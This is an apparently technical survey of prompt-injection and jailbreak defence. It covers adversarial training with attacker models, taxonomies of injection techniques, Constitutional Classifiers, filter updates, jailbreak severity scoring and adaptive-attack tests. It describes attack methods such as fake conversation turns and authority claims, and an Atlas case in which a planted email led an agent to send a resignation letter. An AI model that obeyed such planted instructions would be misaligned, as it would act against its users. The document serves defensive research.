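An attacker model that breaks more scenarios produces more attacks to train on, but the extra attacks may not help. For PIPETTE, He and colleagues ran two attacker models, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on the same 560 AgentDyn scenarios against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. PISmith broke 68.75% of the scenarios at least once and produced 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282. They then trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each set with reinforcement learning, and tested both copies in 40 AgentDojo scenarios with three attacks that neither had been trained on. The most successful of the three hijacked the copy trained on the larger set in 47.5% of scenarios, and the other copy in 27.5%.

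One of the three attacks was ChatInject, a static attack that imitates the markers between conversation turns. The other two, TAP and a genetic search that builds new attacks from earlier ones, each had about 250 tries per scenario.

### Four comparisons

He and colleagues repeated the comparison with supervised fine-tuning and with Llama-8B. On Llama-8B, PISmith collected 1,783 attacks and RL-Hammer collected 1,671. In the table, ASR is the share of the 40 scenarios in which the most successful attack worked. Utility is the share of 97 clean AgentDojo tasks that the model completed.

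| Model and training | ASR, RL-Hammer set | ASR, PISmith set | Utility before training | Utility, RL-Hammer set | Utility, PISmith set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 61.9% | 54.6% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% | 61.9% | 49.5% | 53.6% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 40.2% | 29.9% | 25.8% |
| Llama-8B, fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% | 40.2% | 15.5% | 16.5% |

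The larger set trained the weaker model in three of the four settings. But each scenario is worth 2.5 points, and in all but the first comparison the models differ by only one or two scenarios. The first difference, 19 scenarios against 11, is substantial, but two equally robust models would differ by at least that much about one time in ten if their results were independent. The experiment is therefore better evidence that thousands of extra attacks can fail to help than that they do harm.

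The percentages are also high because the team chose 40 scenarios in which static attacks had already worked against the undefended Qwen3-4B. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* rightly treats the results as a stress test on known weak spots.

Fine-tuning gave lower attack success rates than reinforcement learning but usually reduced utility more. After fine-tuning, Llama-8B finished only about 16% of clean tasks, and a model that weak may also fail at the attacker's task. He and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning teaches the model to copy recorded actions but gives it no feedback when it departs from them. The headline result is also harder to interpret because the copy of Qwen3-4B that resisted more attacks finished fewer ordinary tasks.

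### Many wordings of a few techniques

The proposed explanation is mode collapse in technique. An attack's technique is how it gets the model to follow the planted text, for example by claiming that the user's task is already finished.

PISmith and RL-Hammer both have safeguards against repetition, but these measure differences in wording. RL-Hammer found that its model could satisfy such a measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Two attacks that use the same technique can also look different because they contain different names, addresses and account numbers.

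He and colleagues therefore tried to measure technique separately from wording:

1. A language model reads each successful attack and explains how it redirects the agent, leaving out details of the particular task. An attack that combines techniques gets several explanations.
2. An embedding model turns each explanation into a list of numbers.
3. An algorithm looks for 32 basic techniques from which it can approximately rebuild every explanation, using only a few for each.
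4. The language model names each basic technique after reading the explanations that contribute most to it. One of them disguises the attacker's task as an entry in the agent's own to-do list.

The third step is called sparse dictionary learning. It solves

$$\min_{D,\Gamma}\;\tfrac12\lVert X-D\Gamma\rVert_F^2+\alpha\lVert\Gamma\rVert_{1,1}$$

where the columns of $X$ are the explanations, the columns of $D$ are the basic techniques, and $\Gamma$ holds the weights that combine them. The first term is the error in rebuilding the explanations. The second adds up the absolute sizes of the weights, so the algorithm prefers to use few techniques for each explanation, and $\alpha$ sets how strong that preference is. The columns of $D$ can have a length of at most 1, because otherwise the algorithm could reduce the second term just by making the columns longer and the weights smaller.

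To score a new attack, the algorithm finds the mixture of basic techniques closest to the attack's explanation. A second language model then uses descriptions of the five most important techniques in that mixture to rate how fully they account for the attack. This rating, rescaled from 0 to 1, is the Explainability Score. A reworded version of a familiar attack should score near 1, and an attack that uses a new technique should score near 0.

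If an attacker model keeps discovering techniques, a dictionary built from its attacks should account for unseen attacks increasingly well. The team tested this with ChatInject, rebuilding the dictionary every 25 training steps from all the successful attacks so far. RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-8B. PISmith's score stagnated or drifted down after the first 50 steps.

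The downward drift is odd because adding attacks to a collection can't remove techniques from it. He and colleagues suggest that repeated techniques may dominate the error that the algorithm minimises. If so, the score depends partly on how common each technique is, and a low score doesn't prove that a technique is missing. They also haven't checked the language model's ratings against human ones.

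### A reward for new techniques

PIPETTE uses the same score to reward its attacker model. In addition to the usual reward for success, each attack earns

$$r=s\,(1-E)$$

where $s$ is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it failed, and $E$ is its Explainability Score. A successful attack with a score of 0.9 earns 0.1, and one with a score of 0.2 earns 0.8. A failed attack earns nothing, however original it is.

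The dictionary has to change during training, or the attacker model could find one technique outside it and repeat that technique indefinitely. But if the team rebuilt the dictionary only from recent attacks, the attacker model could go back to old ones. PIPETTE therefore keeps the earlier explanations and, every 25 steps, adds the explanations of successful attacks that scored below 0.5.

PIPETTE's attacker model collected 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B and 2,112 on Llama-8B. The same two training methods then gave these results on the same tests:

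| Model and training | ASR, PIPETTE set | Utility, PIPETTE set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 20.0% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 2.5% | 58.8% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10.0% | 35.1% |
| Llama-8B, fine-tuning | 5.0% | 29.9% |

Training on PIPETTE's sets gives a lower attack success rate than training on either of the other sets in all four settings. But PIPETTE's sets were also the largest, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity. A cleaner experiment would train on equal numbers of attacks from each collection.

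The full method also changes how the defender trains. Before each tool call, the model reasons about whether the latest data contains an attempt to redirect it and whether the call serves the user's goal. For the token-by-token signal, the training program compares each token's probability under a prompt to ignore the planted text with its probability under a prompt to obey it, and rewards tokens that are more likely under the first prompt. With these changes, utility ended slightly above its original level, at 65.0% for Qwen3-4B and 41.2% for Llama-8B.

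He and colleagues then also ran TAP and the genetic search against larger models. The table includes SecOPD, an earlier defence that trains a model to act on attacked data as it would on clean data.

| Model | Defence | ASR, TAP | ASR, genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-8B | PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40.0% | 70.0% |
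| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | None added | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% |

These reductions are large, but the share of user tasks that Qwen3.6-27B completed under attack fell from 97.5% to 90.0% with the genetic search. The model that wrote the attacks had only 4 billion parameters, and a stronger attacker or a larger query budget might do better. PIPETTE also makes a single pass and collects all its attacks on the untrained model, so it can't find weaknesses that the training introduces.

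### Coverage of a published list

Dictionaries learned from different teams' attacks are hard to compare. AutoPI, the attacker built by Damianakis and Psounis, instead uses their fixed taxonomy, PIAtlas, which divides prompt injections into six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques according to how the attacker constructs the text. Attacks in one class disguise where the text came from, while those in another give the model a social reason to comply. Technique coverage is the share of the 34 techniques for which an attacker found at least one working attack.

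AutoPI needs no training. For each scenario, a language model writes one attack per sub-technique and then revises the failures, up to 529 attempts in all. In another mode, the model doesn't use the taxonomy and instead keeps revising a strong attack supplied with the benchmark. The table compares both modes with two other attackers on AgentDojo, with Qwen3.6-35B as the target. One is PIMiner, which builds a library of strategies in advance. The other is the attacker model from *Climbing the Hill*, which was trained on a series of harder targets.

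| Attacker | Techniques covered, of 34 | Scenarios broken with equal compute |
|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, taxonomy sweep | 31 | 42.9% |
| AutoPI, revising one attack | 20 | 68.2% |
| PIMiner | 22 | 57.3% |
| *Climbing the Hill* | 21 | 84.1% |

The attacker that broke the most scenarios used about two-thirds of the techniques and relied heavily on a few. In over 99% of its successful attacks, it claimed some kind of authority. A developer who chose a source of training data by attack success rate alone would choose this attacker.

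AutoPI has an advantage in this comparison because it writes its attacks from the same taxonomy that measures coverage. Damianakis and Psounis had another model label every attack from its text alone. They also compared equal numbers of successes, since a larger sample tends to contain more techniques. With 98 successes each, AutoPI's sweep covered 22.9 techniques on average, PIMiner 20.4 and *Climbing the Hill* 16.5. AutoPI's lead over PIMiner is therefore much smaller than the gap between 31 and 22. They didn't train a defender on any of these attacks, so it remains untested whether wider coverage of this taxonomy produces a more robust model.

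### The weakest class

Coverage matters for testing as well as training, because an attacker needs only one technique that works. Damianakis and Psounis express this as an inequality. Let $C$ be all the classes of attack, and let $R_c$ be the share of scenarios in which the model survives the best attacker who uses only class $c$. If a tester tries only the classes in a smaller set $S$, then

$$\min_{c\in S}R_c\;\ge\;\min_{c\in C}R_c$$

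Suppose the email assistant resists appeals to authority in 95% of scenarios, disguised spelling in 90%, and text that imitates the developer in 40%. A test without the last class gives a worst case of 90%, when the true figure is 40%. The estimate is right only if the test includes the class that the assistant resists least often. An attacker who can choose a different class for each scenario may push the figure below 40%, because the assistant may resist one class in a given scenario but fail against another.

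A wide search can miss the class of attack that the model is worst at resisting. Damianakis and Psounis cite an example from Google DeepMind's safety and security report on Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts, but only 36% when the attacker was limited to fake conversation turns. The general attacker could also use fake turns, so a perfect search would have done at least as well as the restricted one. Damianakis and Psounis say Google rewards its red-teaming system for finding new kinds of manipulation but not for new wordings. They add that Google hasn't published its list of techniques or its coverage figures.

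### Evidence from other training runs

Before PIPETTE, the same four researchers trained Qwen3-4B on static attacks plus attacks generated by RL-Hammer. The generated attacks clustered around two templates. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attack success rate on one unseen family of static attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

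The 25.7% rate was measured before any adversarial training, so comparing against it doesn't isolate the effect of adding the repetitive attacks to the static ones. Training reduced the average ASR on unseen static attacks from 33.3% to 19.6%, and the genetic search's success rate from 57.5% to 40.0%. A developer looking only at the average would miss that the model, though harder to attack overall, had become easier to attack in one way.

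In a second trial, the team trained RL-Hammer in five phases, used the attacks from each phase to train a fresh defender, and tested the defenders on ChatInject. When RL-Hammer got no reward for new techniques, ASR rose from 20% with the first phase's attacks to 25% with the last. With the reward, ASR fell from 50% to 20%. Both trends fit the theory, but most of the improvement with the reward comes from an unusually bad result in the first phase, and the final defenders differ by only five percentage points.

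According to Damianakis and Psounis, *Adversarial Déjà Vu* found that robustness to unseen jailbreaks improved as the training attacks covered more skills, with the size of the training set held fixed. PIPETTE adapts that study's dictionary method but does not include this comparison. The result for jailbreaks may not carry over to prompt injection.

Damianakis and Psounis cite the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which says Anthropic trained the model to recognise injections in the results of tool calls. Early versions then became more likely to obey instructions planted in text that a user had pasted into the conversation. PIAtlas classifies attacks only by how the attacker constructs the text, not by where the text appears, so even full coverage of its 34 techniques wouldn't have revealed this gap.

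### Auditing an attack set

A developer can check for these problems before and after training:

1. **Remove duplicates by technique.** Label the techniques in each attack from its text alone, then group attacks that share the same techniques, attacker goal and location. Put a limit on the size of each group, but keep several wordings, because a model that sees only one may learn to recognise the sentence instead of the technique. Count locations too, such as emails, web pages and pasted text.

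2. **Plot coverage against size.** Put the attacks in the order of their discovery and count the techniques found so far. Suppose a set of 7,000 attack emails contains 18 techniques after the first 1,000 and 20 at the end. The last 6,000 have added two techniques, and collecting more from the same source is unlikely to add many. Record each technique's share as well, since a single example is enough to count as coverage. To compare two sets, draw random samples of equal size from each.

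3. **Hold out whole techniques.** Remove every attack that uses a chosen technique, train the defender on the rest, and test it with an attacker restricted to that technique. Real injections often combine techniques (the median template in a curated collection uses three), so removing only the attacks named after the technique would leave examples of it in the training data. Train a second defender on a set of the same size that includes the technique. If the first defender does much worse, its resistance depends on having seen that technique in training. Measure utility for both, and repeat the test with several techniques.

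4. **Check the judges.** One judge decides whether an attack worked and another decides which techniques it uses, and either can be wrong. People should review a sample of both kinds of decision. Damianakis and Psounis had Claude Opus 5.5 label each attack three times and kept the labels that at least two runs agreed on. On a small reference set, a single run found 87% of the sub-techniques present, and 89% of its labels were correct. Safety filters also blocked some of the labelling, which left out about 10% of the scenarios PIMiner had broken, so the developer should record how many attacks have no label. The final test should also use a different success judge from the one used in training, as Padmakumar and colleagues did for attacker goals they had held out.

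## Training filters and updating them after release

A developer who finds a gap in the email assistant's defences can retrain the assistant, but that may make it worse at ordinary work. The developer can instead use a filter, a separate classifier that screens what goes into the model or comes out of it. The model's weights stay the same, so it behaves as before on any request the filter lets through. A filter is also usually much smaller than the model, so retraining it may take only hours.

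Filters have costs of their own. They add compute to every request and block some harmless ones. They also protect only a model that the developer runs, since anyone who holds the weights can run the model without the filter. (Filters for pretraining data do a different job, which is to keep knowledge out of the model in the first place.)

### Training from written rules

Anthropic trains its filters, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers, on examples generated from written rules. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, set out to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a field. They concentrated on these because a novice trying to make a chemical weapon would need reliable answers to many questions in a row. They built the filters as follows:

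1. They wrote a "constitution", a list of harmful and harmless kinds of content in ordinary language. Purifying restricted chemicals is on the harmful list, and explaining high-school chemistry is on the harmless one.
2. A language model with no safety training wrote requests in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed any accidental refusals.
3. Language models translated and reworded the examples and put them into the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several changes.
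4. A language model read descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and wrote new attacks, including long ones and ones spread over several turns.
5. The team added a pool of harmless requests and answers, then fine-tuned one language model as an input filter and another as an output filter.

The developer covers a new danger by editing the rules and generating new data. The rules need to define what is harmless as well as what is harmful, because otherwise the filters block too many legitimate requests.

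The output filter can't wait for the end of an answer, because users see the text as the model writes it. After every token, the filter therefore estimates the probability that the full answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Its training loss is

$$L=\lambda L_{\text{text}}+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{BCE}(y,\,p_t)$$

where $y$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and $p_t$ is the estimate after $t$ tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, grows as the estimate gets further from $y$. The first term is the ordinary loss for predicting text, which stops the filter from changing too much as it learns its new task.

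At the start of training, $p_t$ is the estimate at token $t$ alone. Sharma and colleagues then gradually replace it with the highest estimate so far. This matches how the filter is used, since one high estimate ends the answer. They start with the estimate at each token because using the highest estimate would let only one token contribute to each update, which can make training unstable.

### Results for two versions

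The published results come from two versions of the system, and it's easy to combine them by mistake.

| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the rules | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Main test | People, for over 3,000 hours | Generated jailbreak attempts |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | ASR per attempt fell from 86% to under 5% |
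| Ordinary traffic refused | About 44% | 0.38 percentage points more than without filters |

To test the prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part. They tried to get the model to answer ten questions, and an answer counted if it contained at least half as much of the relevant detail as an unprotected model's answer. None of the 113 reports showed qualifying answers to all ten. Based on usage logs, participants spent an estimated 3,242 to 7,417 hours on the task.

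One report seemed to succeed, but a software error had let through up to 128 tokens after the filter flagged the answer. Most of the other high-scoring reports exploited the grading, for example with very long answers that happened to mention the right topics.

The prototype's refusal rate makes the result of its human test less impressive, since a filter that blocks almost half of ordinary traffic will block many attacks too. The later version is practical to use, but it didn't go through the same human test. It increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. When the team applied the improved method to rules covering all four kinds of weapon, the filters refused about 1.74% of traffic.

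The team also replayed a sample of prompts from the human test to compare the layers of defence. About 14% succeeded against a model with safety training alone, 2% with an input filter added, and 0.5% with both filters. In separate experiments, larger filters, more training data and more kinds of rewording generally improved detection.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Even an accurate filter mostly flags harmless requests if attacks are rare. Suppose that 1 request in 100,000 is an attack, and that the filter catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests. Out of 10 million requests:

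| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless | 9,999,900 | about 10,000 |

The filter flags about 105 harmless requests for every attack it catches. In general, if a share $p$ of requests are attacks, the filter catches a share $r$ of them, and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless requests, the number of false alarms per attack caught is

$$\frac{(1-p)\,f}{p\,r}$$

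Catching every attack would only reduce the number of false alarms per attack caught from 105 to 100, while halving the false-positive rate would reduce it to about 53. If 1 request in 1,000 were an attack, the unchanged filter would raise only about one false alarm for each attack it caught.

Less than 1% of the flagged requests in the example are attacks. A flag may therefore be enough reason to withhold one answer, but it is a poor basis for closing someone's account. When attacks are this rare, almost everything a filter refuses in ordinary traffic is harmless, so its refusal rate on that traffic is nearly the same as its false-positive rate.

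An average false-alarm rate doesn't show which users are affected. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more noticeably for chemistry questions, so a chemistry student will be wrongly refused far more often than someone asking for recipes.

Developers sometimes deliberately accept more false alarms. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" in the cybersecurity filters for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in 2026. The filters block many requests that are probably harmless, because a threshold that allowed them would also let through more of the dangerous ones. Anthropic set a larger margin for this model than for its earlier ones.

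### The 2026 successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) redesigned the filters after finding two weaknesses in the earlier design. Some attacks got harmful requests past the input filter, and others produced answers whose meaning the output filter couldn't recognise without seeing the question. Such attacks also made the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another.

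The first change was an exchange filter, which reads each answer together with its question. It used about 50% more compute than the earlier pair of filters.

The second change was to use two filters in sequence. A small filter checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger filter, which decides whether to block them. The small filter can raise many false alarms because each one uses some extra compute but doesn't by itself cause a refusal. It was about a third the size of the larger filter and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the larger filter uses one unit of compute per exchange, the two together use an average of about $0.33+0.10=0.43$ units.

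The third change replaced the small filter with a probe, which reads the activations of the model it protects. The model computes these anyway, so the probe only multiplies them by a set of weights and adds up the results. For one pair of open-weight models, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate filter takes 8 billion.

Training a probe raises a problem, because the labels apply to whole conversations but the probe has to judge every token. Suppose two conversations begin with the same ordinary chemistry questions and only one goes on to ask about weapons. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to give the shared opening a 50% chance of being harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the tokens:

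$$L=\sum_t w_t\,\mathrm{BCE}\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big),\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}}$$

Here $\bar z_t$ is the probe's score averaged over 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger the probe, and $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability. In the harmful conversation, a token scoring −4 gets about 1/3,000 of the weight of one scoring 4, so the probe can treat the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In the harmless conversation, a single high score would take most of the weight and incur a large penalty.

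In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate filter, and the decision depends on a roughly equal mix of their scores. The mix works better than either score alone, probably because the probe and the filter tend to make different mistakes.

The table compares the designs. A serious break is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

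| Design | Compute, relative to the earlier design | Serious breaks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, separate input and output filters | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange filter | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two filters in sequence | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then filter | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is in compute, which fell by a factor of about 29 relative to the earlier design. Anthropic's headline figure of 40 is relative to the exchange filter. The refusal rate improved less than the paper's main comparison suggests. The paper compares 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but its own version of the earlier design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

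The evidence for greater robustness is weaker because testers found so few breaks. If the final system were no more robust than the earlier design, there would still be about a one-in-nine chance of testers finding at most one serious break. The systems also guarded different models, and the prizes and questions changed between tests.

Testers found four methods that got the model to answer all eight questions under the earlier design, after an average of 27 self-reported hours of work. They found one such method against the exchange filter, after 100 hours. Experts outside the bounty programme later used automated tools and considerable effort to find universal jailbreaks against the two filters in sequence. Nobody found one against the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing.

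### Updating a filter

A break found after release can be disruptive. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reports that Amazon found a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards, the US government restricted the model's export, and the model was unavailable for three weeks. It returned with the larger safety margin. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards*, a second-hand account, reports that a new filter blocks over 99% of attempts using the reported method. That figure doesn't measure how well the filter stops other methods.

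A developer can treat each update as a task with six steps:

1. Spot a new attack. It may come from a user's report, a contest, an attacker model or monitoring of live traffic.
2. Generate variants, so that the filter learns more than one wording of the attack.
3. Retrain the filter on the variants together with the older attacks and harmless examples.
4. Check for lost utility. Set the threshold on one collection of harmless requests, then measure false alarms on another, with a separate figure for specialist subjects close to the forbidden ones.
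5. Check for forgotten defences by testing the filter on held-out attacks of every earlier kind.
6. Release the filter in shadow mode first, so that it scores live traffic without blocking anything, and then switch it on.

The fourth step needs a large sample. A filter that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests will flag about five in a sample of 5,000, which is too few to show whether an update has raised the rate to 0.15%. Shadow mode helps because live traffic is plentiful. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system in shadow mode for a month.

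In the fifth step, an average catch rate can conceal a serious loss. Suppose the old filter catches 95% of attacks of each of 20 kinds, while the new one catches 98% of 19 kinds but only 40% of the last. The new filter's average is still about 95%, but an attacker who returns to the last kind will get through 60% of the time. The developer should compare the two filters on each kind of attack, at the same false-positive rate. If the new filter has a higher false-positive rate, it may seem better only because it blocks more of everything.

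*Rapid Response* (2024) tested the second and third steps on a public benchmark. A system took a few examples of a jailbreak, generated similar ones and used them to fine-tune a filter. Jailbreaks like the examples and unfamiliar ones both succeeded much less often, while refusals of harmless requests rose modestly. The experiments indicated that generating variants was important for resisting new attacks when only a few examples were available. The models and attacks are now old, but developers have since built similar loops around commercial products.

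### OpenAI's loop for Atlas

One such loop protects the agent in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser. The agent can read pages, click and type for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker model that, like GPT-Red, was trained through reinforcement learning and could test and revise an injection before submitting it. A simulator showed the attacker how the agent would respond, including the agent's private reasoning.

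In one case, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the chief executive a resignation letter on the user's behalf. OpenAI says the attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming or in outside reports.

When the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains the agent on it, giving priority to attacks that still work. It also uses the records to improve monitoring, the agent's standing instructions and other safeguards around the model. These other changes are closer to updating a filter, since they don't change the model's weights. OpenAI can also use attacks it sees from outsiders in the same process. In December 2025, the company released a newly trained agent to all Atlas users after its attacker found a new class of injection.

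OpenAI published no success rates from before or after that update, and no results on whether the agent had become worse at ordinary tasks or lost earlier defences. The account shows that a company can run the loop on a live product, but not how much protection each round adds. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

### Deciding what to fix first

Developers often have more reported attacks than they can fix at once, and they may disagree with the people who report them about how serious each one is. Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies dispute the severity of findings, set their own timetables for updates and don't guarantee that they will act.

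In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, proposed a common scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Kumari, in *Explained*, describes it as a way for organisations to identify the most serious weaknesses and decide which to fix first. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* gives the four scores, each from 0 to 3:

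- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available. A 3 means that the model performs about as well as it would with no safeguards.
- Capability scope is the range of tasks it works for. A 0 means one specific action or target, and a 3 means at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack.
- Ease of deployment is how little skill and human guidance it takes to use.
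- Ease of discovery is how easily someone could find it. A 3 means that anyone can look it up.

The scores combine into a rating from low to critical, but capability gain limits how far the others can raise or lower it. Consider two hypothetical jailbreaks:

| | Well-known trick for flooding a website with traffic | Secret method that removes all cyber safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 3 |
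| Capability scope | 0 | 3 |
| Ease of deployment | 3 | 1 |
| Ease of discovery | 3 | 0 |

The developer should address the second jailbreak first, even though the totals, 6 and 7, are close and few people could find it. Attackers can already buy the service the first jailbreak provides on the black market, so that jailbreak gains them nothing and the developer can leave it to ordinary procedures.

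Anthropic published a similar draft in July 2026, which shows how a score can change over time using the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw at that time, so the jailbreak would have been serious. Every scanner now detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would score zero for capability gain. Under the draft, the final rating can be higher than the scores indicate, for instance when no fix is likely soon, but never lower.

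Other companies' safeguards affect the score too, because an attacker blocked by one model can try another. In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks built from publicly documented techniques against each of four models. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, while a search costing over $14,200 found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A jailbreak of a well-defended model is therefore less urgent if an attacker could get the same help from a poorly defended one.

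The Forum is taking comments on the first version of the scale until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it before then. The scale also covers only jailbreaks that assist cyberattacks, so the email assistant's developer would need a different measure for prompt injections. Capability gain would be a poor guide to their severity, because the harm comes from the assistant's access to the user's mail. An injection that forwards password-reset codes should rank above one that marks a message as read, even if neither gives the attacker new technical abilities.

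## Testing against attackers who adapt

Once a developer has trained the email assistant and put a filter in front of it, the easiest test is to replay a stored attack set and count how many attacks work. This takes little time, and anyone with the same set can repeat it. But it usually makes the assistant look more robust than it is, because the developer has probably trained on similar attacks and most of the stored ones were developed against older models. It also can't show what happens when an attacker rewrites an email that failed.

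Gemini 2.5 resisted replayed attacks far better than new ones that Google developed against it. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, quoted by Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic warns that fixed datasets "can provide a false sense of security". Researchers had already learned this from image classifiers, where defences with excellent test results kept failing against attacks designed to defeat them.

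### Image defences that hid their gradients

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, so a defence can pass a standard test by making the gradient useless. Suppose the defence rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels before the image reaches the classifier. A tiny change to the input usually doesn't alter the rounded image, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow, even though images that fool the classifier still exist.

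Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine supposedly resisted attackers with full access to the model. Seven depended on unusable gradients. Some included a step like rounding. Others added randomness, so that the gradient pointed somewhere different each time, or passed the image through so many rounds of computation that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or became enormous.

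The team found a way around each problem, for example by ignoring the rounding step when they computed the gradient. Their attacks cut the accuracy of six of the seven defences to 9% or less. The seventh kept 55%, but it was tested on handwritten digits, which are much easier to defend than photographs. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training does not depend on hidden gradients, and it kept 47% on CIFAR-10.

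Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs that a test has gone wrong:

- An attack that takes one step does better than an attack that takes many.
- An attacker who can only send queries does better than one who has the weights.
- Some attacks fail even when the attacker may change the image without limit.
- Random guessing finds working attacks where gradient search finds none.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate.

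In each case, an attacker with more power fails to use it, which means the attack is searching badly. A test that shows none of these signs can still be wrong. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) studied defences that add random noise to the network and concluded that the five signs don't catch every case of hidden gradients.

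### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

Developers of image defences responded to the criticism by testing against adaptive attacks. Almost none did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, then attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences. They substantially reduced the accuracy of every one and found that most added no robustness.

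Many of the developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence and had not adapted it to their own. Others had the attack maximise a poor measure of success, so even a perfect search would have failed. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. Several teams had also combined their defence with adversarial training, but the attack they trained against rarely found the model's weaknesses, so they ended up with less robustness than adversarial training gives alone.

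No single attack would have broken all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. A fixed suite such as AutoAttack is therefore not enough on its own.

Some image defences have withstood attackers who adapt, but their protection is limited. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that the robustness gained from adversarial training does not carry over to other threat models, and that certified defences typically guarantee resistance only to changes so small that even larger ones can go unnoticed.

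### Twelve defences for language models

Researchers who moved from images to language models mostly went back to fixed test sets. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere looked for weaknesses that these tests had missed. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports their attacks on twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The table gives the success rate of the strongest automated attack on each defence.

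| Type of defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra text tells the model what to trust or what to refuse | Spotlighting 99%, prompt sandwiching 95%, RPO 98% |
| Training | The model trains on known attacks | Circuit breaking 100%, StruQ 100%, Meta-SecAlign 96% |
| Filtering | A separate classifier looks for attacks | Protect AI 90%, PromptGuard 94%, Model Armor 90%, PIGuard 71% |
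| Secret knowledge | A hidden check reveals whether the input has redirected the model | MELON 95%, Data Sentinel over 80% |

The developers of most of these defences had reported success rates near zero. Meta-SecAlign's figure on AgentDojo, for example, was 2%. The rates in the table aren't comparable with each other, because the team followed each defence's own test where it could. (The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy on the attacker's task, which was about as high as with no defence.)

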